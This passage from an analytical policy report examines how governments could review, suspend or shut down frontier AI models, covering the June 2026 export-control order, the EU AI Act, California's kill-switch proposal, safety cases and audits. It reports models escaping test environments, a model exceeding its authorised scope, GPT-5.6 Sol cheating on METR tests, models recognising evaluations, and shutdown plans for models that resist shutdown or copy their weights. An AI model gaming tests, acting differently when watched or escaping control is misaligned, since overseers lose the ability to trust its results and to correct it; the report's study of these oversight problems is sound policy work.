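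The new classifier continued to affect legitimate users after the halt ended. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Such mistakes add up quickly when nearly everyone is honest. Suppose people send 10 million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 are attempts at misuse.

| Classifier | Misuse it catches | Harmless requests it blocks | Misuse missed each day | Harmless requests blocked each day |
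|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 1% | 50 | About 100,000 |
| New | 99% | 2% | 10 | About 200,000 |

The new classifier would stop 40 more attempts a day and block about 100,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 2,500 for each extra attempt stopped. That could be worthwhile if one attempt might shut down a hospital and a blocked user still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model. It would be a poor trade-off if the attempts were trivial, or if the people behind them could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has not published the real figures, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

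On the day of the order, Anthropic also objected more broadly that a rule of withdrawing a model after any narrow failure would halt nearly all new releases, because it suspects that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to get around. The argument resembles the one against demanding proof of zero risk. It is persuasive against that rule, but officials never said they were applying it. Nobody knew how serious a failure had to be to justify a halt, and Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

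### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. According to the Miami Herald, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

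OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary but objected to making such reviews "the long-term default" (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The limits ended in early July, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). A White House official then denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

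The request had clear advantages over the Anthropic order. OpenAI's customers did not lose a model they already relied on, and the partners could use the new one while officials examined it. The request delayed the public release by about two weeks, but as in the Anthropic case, officials published no findings that showed whether the delay had reduced any danger.

It was also only partly voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor have two models taken offline in an evening. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that complies with such a warning has no order it can challenge in court.

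## Legal powers to review or stop frontier AI models

The Commerce Department used an export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Legislators in Europe and the United States have also passed laws on frontier AI, but most only require developers to publish and report information. The exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission take a model off the European market. California may create a similar power. A report its government released in November 2026 proposes emergency shutdown orders.

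| Regime | Who reviews a model, and when | Who must prove what | Can the authority stop a model? | Who checks the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, mainly after release | The developer must document how it manages serious risks, and the Commission must justify any measure | Yes, in the EU | The EU's courts |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Nobody has to prove anything | No | No outside body, since the criteria are classified |
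| White House accord, September 2026 | The company's own board and auditor | Nobody has to prove anything | No | The accord gives the government no power to check |
| California's SB 53 and SB 813 | The developer, which reports to the state | The state must prove that a developer broke the rules | No | State courts |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, which reports to the state | Much as in California | No | State courts |
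| California's November 2026 proposal | Licensed evaluators, during training and after release | The developer must prove compliance, and the state needs evidence of an imminent catastrophe | Yes, in an emergency | Courts, once the order is in force |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

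Enforcement can go through four steps:

1. The Commission requests documents and other information. It began sending such requests in late August 2026.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access.
3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
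4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act uses the word "request" even for a withdrawal, but the possible fine makes the request much closer to an order. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, though that might not deter a company that expected to earn several times as much from the model.

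The Act sets a clearer standard of proof for mild measures than for severe ones. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't repeat that condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still apply the test from *Pfizer*, which rules out action on purely hypothetical risks.

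The Commission must also state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond, although it can skip the hearing in urgent cases. Anthropic got neither written reasons nor a hearing in June.

The Commission must learn that something is wrong before it can use any of these powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the Commission and has not said whether it reported the second. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this, because the duty to report depends on the definition of a "serious incident", which lists outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure.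 An AI agent that broke into a computer system but did little damage might not qualify, even though a regulator would learn a lot from the break-in.

The Act is also better suited to products on sale than to models still in the laboratory. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market can't prevent such an escape if the model isn't on the market yet.

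### Voluntary review in Washington

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, the White House issued an executive order that set up a federal review of new models. The Treasury and the National Security Agency run classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Blaze that is critical of the order. A developer may then submit its model, and the government has up to 30 days to examine it before the developer shares it with anyone else.

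The White House stressed that this was not licensing or pre-clearance. If officials discovered a serious danger on the last day, the order would not let them delay the release. They would have to persuade the developer or use another law. The export controls imposed later that month made it much more credible that officials would use another law, which gives developers a stronger reason to submit their models than the order itself does.

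Because the criteria are classified, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them consistently. A developer's rivals would also want to know whether the "trusted partners" that receive a model first were chosen because they defend important systems or because they have good contacts. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

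The government also has little capacity for this work. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which evaluated the safeguards on Fable 5, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings. A developer could also more easily dismiss findings it disagreed with if the testers answered to the president's staff.

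On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its promises might be embarrassed, but the accord gives no official the power to stop its model.

Congress could create a binding federal power, but the president could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* by Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong regulation. Wiblin sees some signs that "kill switches", ways to shut a model down quickly, could win that much support.

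### State laws based on disclosure

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Critics had objected to its new liability for harm caused by AI and its requirement that developers include a way to shut models down, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and release transparency reports, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

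SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so a developer could publish an honest account of weak precautions and still release its model.

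There is a reasonable case for starting with a reporting law like SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence while companies keep working. But it gives the state no power to stop a model if a report reveals a danger.

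In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for those organisations. Neither SB 813 nor SB 53 lets the organisations or the state block a model's release.

New York and Illinois followed the California model. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that ban and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar disclosure framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the states still disagree with each other and with foreign governments about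 definitions and scope, so an incident that counts in one place may not count in another.

State officials can also sue after the damage is done. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit may make a developer more careful next time, but it is a slow way to stop an attack.

### California's proposed shutdown power

In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models. California's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

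The developer would still have the first responsibility for shutting down its models. It would need a tested plan, and an independent evaluator would check whether the plan worked. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the tests would cover cases where a model resists shutdown or copies its weights elsewhere, or where outsiders get hold of the controls. The developer would have to work out the plan with cloud providers, and the plan could involve stopping a training run, disabling autonomous agents or restricting access, the newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

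The state could intervene if the developer did not contain the danger itself. Press accounts differ on how strong the state's evidence would have to be. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency) reports that the state would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Other accounts give the standard as "credible" evidence. The difference could decide a case, because a judge might accept one well-documented warning from a reliable laboratory as credible but expect a second tester to confirm it before finding it compelling.

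The earlier formula for comparing false alarms with missed dangers favours the lower standard. If failing to stop a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as shutting down a safe one, an official should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, and evidence of a 1 per cent chance would hardly be compelling. But a low standard would make it easier for a governor to punish a company for political reasons, and an immediate order could do a lot of damage before anyone proved the motive.

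To limit that danger, the proposal would require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. Under such a rule, officials in the Fable 5 case would have had to consider whether limiting the model to vetted organisations was enough before cutting off everybody. Officials would also have to rescind an order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

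A developer could challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it, but it would stay in force unless the court agreed. That makes sense for a model that might do serious damage within hours. A judge would then have to understand the evidence very quickly, perhaps with the developer and the state presenting conflicting test results.

Limiting the power to cases where a company fails to act could cause disputes over whether it did fail. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the power as applying when companies "refuse to take action". Under California's proposal, the legality of the June order might have depended on whether Anthropic had refused to fix Fable 5. Legislators could avoid some of these disputes by setting a deadline for the developer's response and requiring both sides to keep a written record.

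The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. If a model's weights have been stolen or published, the developer can switch off only its own copy. The power is therefore much more useful before a model leaves the developer's control, which is one reason the report also proposes faster reporting and continuous inspection.

### Inspection and limits on automated research

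Most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Developers would have to report every loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Harmless failures can be early warnings, like those Boeing recorded on the MD-11.

Licensed evaluators would have continuing access to each large developer's models, staff and information, and would send the state their unredacted findings. According to Wiblin, the developer would have to prove that it met the state's minimum standards. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing the model further until it proved compliance. This reverses the position under SB 53 and would apply even before release.

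The evaluators would need some independence from the companies they inspect. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report suggests that the state could assign evaluators to developers and revoke the licences of those that were not independent or competent enough. There are still too few qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth, so a strict rule could delay releases just because no evaluator was available.

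California could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, and the state could cap the share they used for automated AI research. This research could still grow under the cap if developers bought more chips. With a 20 per cent cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for it, and one that expanded to 200,000 chips could use 40,000. Wiblin also warns that companies might relabel their research to get around the cap, so the rules would need to define automated AI research carefully.

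Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. When he welcomed the recommendations, he mentioned the shutdown power but not the cap on automated research. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, called the recommendations on independent evaluation encouraging. He helped write *Trust but Verify* before he joined the company.

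California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. An urgency law needs a two-thirds vote in both houses but takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. Democrats hold that many seats, though they could lose the vote if a few of them objected to the strictest provisions. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Developers could then sue, and Wiblin expects them to argue that the law violates free speech, regulates activity outside California or denies them due process by shutting a model down before a hearing.

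### When a developer holds back its own model

Developers have sometimes stopped models without being ordered to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own and proposed legislation, and OpenAI published a parallel essay.

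A developer can act sooner than a regulator because it sees the test results first and can hold a model back on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court. No customers relied on GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it was also less disruptive than withdrawing Fable 5.

But the developer also decides when the pause ends. It can change the conditions privately or release the model after a rival does, and outsiders usually have no right to see the tests. Regulators can be just as secretive, as the June order showed, but a law can require them to give reasons and let a court review their decisions. A developer that shelves a public release may also keep using the model internally, and an agent could still escape during a test.

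A voluntary pause binds only the company that makes it, and that company has a weaker reason to pause than the public does. Suppose again that a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed danger 99, which makes society's threshold for a delay 1 per cent. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own threshold is about 9 per cent:

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 0.09

If the developer would also lose customers to a rival during the delay, doubling its cost to 2 units, the threshold would rise to about 17 per cent. Society does not bear this extra cost, because the rival gains the customers. A rule that delayed both companies' models would remove the extra cost, so even a self-interested developer has a reason to ask for legislation. It also has a reason to propose rules that it already meets and its rivals do not.

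## Which of these procedures carry over to frontier AI

Approval, suspension and expert consultation each depend on conditions that older technologies usually meet. For example, a drug maker can test a medicine on people like those who will take it, and the FAA knows which airlines own which aircraft. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

### Making the developer prove safety

If a law put the burden of proof on AI developers, they would need a way to meet it. Many researchers favour the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

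A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that the model has the knowledge but safeguards stop it from answering. The first argument would need evidence from tests with the safeguards switched off, and the second would need evidence that skilled attackers had tried to get round the safeguards and failed. A thousand refused requests would be poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because a model can refuse to give information it has.

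Feakins and colleagues think that existing AI safety cases often leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. One case, for example, goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. They also object that developers tend to build the case at the end of development and base it on tests having found nothing wrong. An aircraft is considered safe partly because its designers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of a crash, not just because it didn't crash in tests. For a model, such decisions might include changing the training methods to limit what it learns about weapons.

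A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues link this danger to a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. The danger is greatest when the developer both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. An outside reviewer could help, but only with the power to demand more tests and reject the case. The reviewer would also need methods for problems that older industries seldom had. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for some of these problems, including models that change after approval and tests with no agreed right answer.

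### Approval before training or release

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine an approval system in which developers would need a government agency's permission to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They consider it sound policy and take three American regulators as models. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The FDA follows a medicine from laboratory research through human trials to sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues permits to build and operate reactors and requires features that prevent accidents.

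The FDA's staged trials probably suit AI best. A developer's staff and software agents may use a model well before customers can, so a regulator could first allow limited use inside the company, much as the FDA allows small trials before large ones. A check on manufacturing would add little, because every copy of a model's weights is identical.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes regulation that begins before a model is trained. Developers would first have to notify the government of very large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually get approval in advance. Releasing a model would require a separate approval based on independent tests. The government could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to take part. When Belfield wrote, American developers were subject to an executive order on reporting and safety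 testing, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

Advocates of approval argue that governments usually act after a disaster, which could be too late with AI. Mark and Scher point out that the FAA itself was a response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The nuclear comparison supports acting early but has limits. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some recommend the nuclear industry's rule that a developer must show that certain risks are below a set threshold. Nuclear regulators know that radioactive material has to stay inside the reactor, but the same literature notes that AI models are opaque and change quickly, and that people disagree about the dangers.

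Critics of approval fear that it would entrench the largest companies. Belfield replies that frontier training runs will soon cost billions of dollars, so compliance would cost little by comparison. A $20 million safety case would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion training run. But if a smaller company could build an equally capable model for $50 million, the same safety case would add 40 per cent. Exempting that company would protect competition but leave an equally dangerous model unexamined.

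In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports mandatory national requirements based on capability. To avoid entrenching incumbents, Lehane would limit the rules to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Capability and resources usually go together, but a law would have to specify which criterion applies when a laboratory meets only one. OpenAI is itself an incumbent, though the rules it proposes would also apply to it. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories now largely set their own rules. That is plausible if the government pays for some of the testing and decides applications quickly, since a long wait is harder on a small company than on a large one.

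### Whether the Constitution allows licensing

An American licensing law would also face a free-speech challenge. Courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get official permission before they publish, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In the 1990s a programmer named Bernstein wanted to teach and publish his encryption software as academic work, and he challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A federal court agreed that the First Amendment protected the software.

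Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They don't expect it to cover model weights, which are machine instructions that no human reads. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions. If the First Amendment does apply, they think a licensing system could still survive with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

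The last safeguard appears to rule out making developers prove that their models are safe. But a law could split the burden of proof. The developer would have to produce the evidence, including a full safety case and access for testers. If the agency then refused a licence, it would have to persuade a court that the evidence showed an unacceptable risk. A developer that withheld evidence would get no licence, but if the evidence was inconclusive, the court would rule for the developer. This is weaker than the rule for medicines, but it might be as far as an American law could go without risking being struck down, unless the courts decide that licensing a model regulates what the model does rather than what anyone expresses.

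Opponents can reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so function and language are hard to separate. Safety training can also shift a model's political slant by accident. The objection is weakest for tests of conduct, such as whether a model breaks into computers. A rule against instructions for biological weapons is more clearly about content, so the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that the groups planned an imminent attack.

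### What 3 million clean trials would show

Suppose the law required a developer to show that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations. The developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure, by the three-over-n rule. An AI developer, unlike a drug company, could run that many before release. If 1,000 copies of the model worked in parallel and each test took 10 seconds, the tests would take less than nine hours. But 3 million tasks of 10 hours each would take the same 1,000 copies more than three years.

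Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a service that handles 10 million conversations a day could have 10 failures every day. The rule also applies only if the trials resemble real use, which is difficult to arrange for a product that people use for almost anything. Small differences between the trials and real use matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which, 5 to 20 per cent of the time, minor changes of wording altered whether leading models refused harmful requests.

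Attackers are an even bigger problem because they don't behave like a random sample; they keep trying until something works. If each attempt independently has a one in a million chance of success, an attacker who makes 3 million attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then publish the successful wording and let everyone else succeed on the first try. A company that hosts its own model can look for accounts that make thousands of suspicious requests, so monitoring has to be part of the safety case, but the failure rate measured before release may still be wrong a day after release.

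Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on aviation. An authority would set an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs, and a statistical test would calculate an upper bound on the system's failures. They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, where the range of inputs is fairly clear. The certificate explicitly leaves out hostile attacks, so it would be of limited use against the misuse that worried officials about Fable 5.

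Aviation doesn't rely on testing alone. A critical system such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and the 3 billion hours of testing needed to show this would take more than 300,000 years. For software, engineers also trace every piece of code to a written requirement and every requirement to a test. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that this doesn't work for AI because training produces a model's behaviour, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on testing than an aviation regulator does, even though its tests would cover a much smaller share of what could happen.

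### When the measurements disagree

Legislators could avoid estimating rare failures by regulating models according to their abilities. METR (2026) tried to measure one such ability, the "time horizon", in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, and the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical law that requires a licence for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours.

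| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Licence needed, going by the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Yes |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows the same person weighing 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

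With measurements like these, the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof. If the government had to show that the time horizon was above 20 hours, it would fail under the usual method, and under the second method the interval would still include values below 20 hours. If the developer had to show with 95 per cent confidence that the time horizon was below 20 hours, it would fail too. The law could specify how to score cheating, but neither method is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but its ability to find and exploit flaws may be what a regulator of cyber risks is worried about.

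Belfield would instead use the amount of computation in a training run, as the EU does. A developer can calculate that number in advance, and neither the developer nor the regulator can dispute it much. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as better methods produce more capable models from the same amount. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that governments be able to replace a measure as well as update its threshold. A sensible law might use computation only to decide which models need a review, and have people judge the danger using several kinds of evidence.

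### Models that recognise tests

Those people would still depend on models behaving normally during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases, and warns that a model may change its behaviour if it detects that it is being tested. It might behave well to pass, which could hide a danger, or behave badly because it detects that nothing in the simulation is real, which could cause a false alarm.

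There is good evidence that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the tool would pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

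A difference inside a model doesn't prove that the model behaves differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing safety-related behaviour as separate questions. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

A model that recognises when it is being tested could greatly weaken a legal standard based on failure rates. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3 million trials without a failure, only 300,000 would provide information about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. A regulator who didn't know the model recognised tests would still believe the lower figure. The same problem weakens the case for pausing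 to test a model, because a model that hides its behaviour from testers may well be dangerous.

### What audits can add

Because these tests are weak, some researchers would start with disclosure and outside scrutiny rather than approval. Bommasani and colleagues, who in 2025 considered the science of AI evaluation immature, recommend that developers publish more about their safety practices and that governments protect whistleblowers, support independent testing and collect reports of harm. This approach is attractive because reporting can help researchers develop the tests that approval would need to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

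Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone is not enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders may lack the expertise to interpret the rest. They want independent auditors to have access to models, records and staff, and they define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend for the leading companies in the near term, relies less on what a company tells its auditors. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

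Several contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they might benefit from their own proposal, but they are frank about its limits. An audit can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss, such as poor protection against theft or a manager who overrules safety staff. Because an audit can't stop anything, it complements a power to approve or suspend more than it replaces one.

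Audits are especially useful for models that a company uses only internally, because rules on products for sale don't cover them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and EU law, applies to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones. According to Lehane, OpenAI required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. But the company can change or drop this requirement, and without an auditor, outsiders might not know.

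New versions cause a further difficulty. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that the conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. According to Zietsman, an unchanged tool in the same setting keeps its approval. If only the setting changes, the applicant must show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one. If the tool changes, the applicant must requalify whatever the change affects.

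The FDA has a quicker method for medical AI, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and sets the performance limits that would require a new submission. A frontier developer could get approval for a model together with minor updates, such as stricter safeguards, and return for a review before giving the model new tools. Reviews of frontier models need to be quick. If a model is its company's best for only six months, a three-month review takes up half of that time, compared with 2.5 per cent of a medicine's ten years on the market. Mark and Scher see slow administrative procedure as the largest obstacle to approval, ahead of the constitutional one.

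### Switching a model off

A developer can take a hosted model offline in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall weights it has published. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Hatz notes that released weights have no direct parallel in nuclear technology.

Secret information is a closer comparison. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, because little was left to protect.

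This difference affects how cautious a regulator should be before release. In the earlier invented example, a perfect test was worth a year's wait if nobody could prevent the loss after release, but not if monitoring always revealed the danger in time to withdraw the product. A developer could therefore offer a hosted model first and publish its weights after people had used it for a while without serious trouble. Hosted use wouldn't reveal every risk, since an attacker with the weights can do things that a customer can't.

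Such a delay would postpone the benefits of open models. Lehane mentions their value for cybersecurity and for users who need to keep their data on their own machines or in their own country. He adds that most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier. A rule that delayed only models well beyond those already available would not affect most open models.

Even a successful suspension achieves little if attackers can switch to an equally capable rival, which was an issue in the dispute over Fable 5. The FAA handled this by grounding every MD-11, whichever airline owned it. An equivalent AI order would cover every model with the dangerous ability, which would be fairer and more effective than suspending one model, but harder on people who use those models for defence. Lehane cites a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI before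 attackers widely have the same abilities. A general halt would use up some of that period. Officials could reduce the loss by exempting vetted defenders from the start, as they eventually did for Mythos 5.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that any future administration could use the June order as a precedent for acting against a company it disliked, without showing any actual harm. It also fears that foreign governments will avoid depending on American models. The danger of arbitrary action comes mostly from the lack of published criteria and reasons. A law that required officials to publish both, applied the same criteria to every company and let courts review orders quickly would leave officials less freedom than an improvised use of export controls. It wouldn't remove the danger, because officials could still interpret the criteria selectively.

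Others object that any restriction would help China. Abiri (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025) replies that leads in AI don't last long enough to justify giving up safety rules, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is a good answer to the claim that speed brings a lasting advantage. But short leads also limit what a halt in one country can achieve, because developers elsewhere may reach the same ability within months. A delay of months may still give software companies enough time to repair the flaws an AI model could exploit, but a danger with no such defence would require an agreement between countries.

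### Consultation and limits that nobody can trade away

An independent expert body could check each new model against a few fixed limits, in a procedure based on consultation under the Endangered Species Act. This design is speculative, and none of these AI proposals draws on the Act.

| Consultation on a listed species | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| An agency consults if its action may affect the species | A developer consults before it trains or releases a very large model |
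| Biologists judge whether the action would cause jeopardy, whatever it is worth | Experts judge whether the model would cross a fixed limit, whatever it is worth |
| They look for alternatives that avoid jeopardy | They look for safer terms, such as hosted access or vetted customers |
| Nobody may make irreversible commitments in the meantime | The developer may not release the weights in the meantime |
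| Exceeding the permitted harm reopens consultation | A serious incident or a major new ability reopens consultation |

Fixed limits are attractive mainly because they prevent harm from building up through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, compared with the models already available. After ten approvals, the chance could be 10 points higher. A fixed limit on the total chance would prevent this, as the jeopardy limit did in the example of the ten dams.

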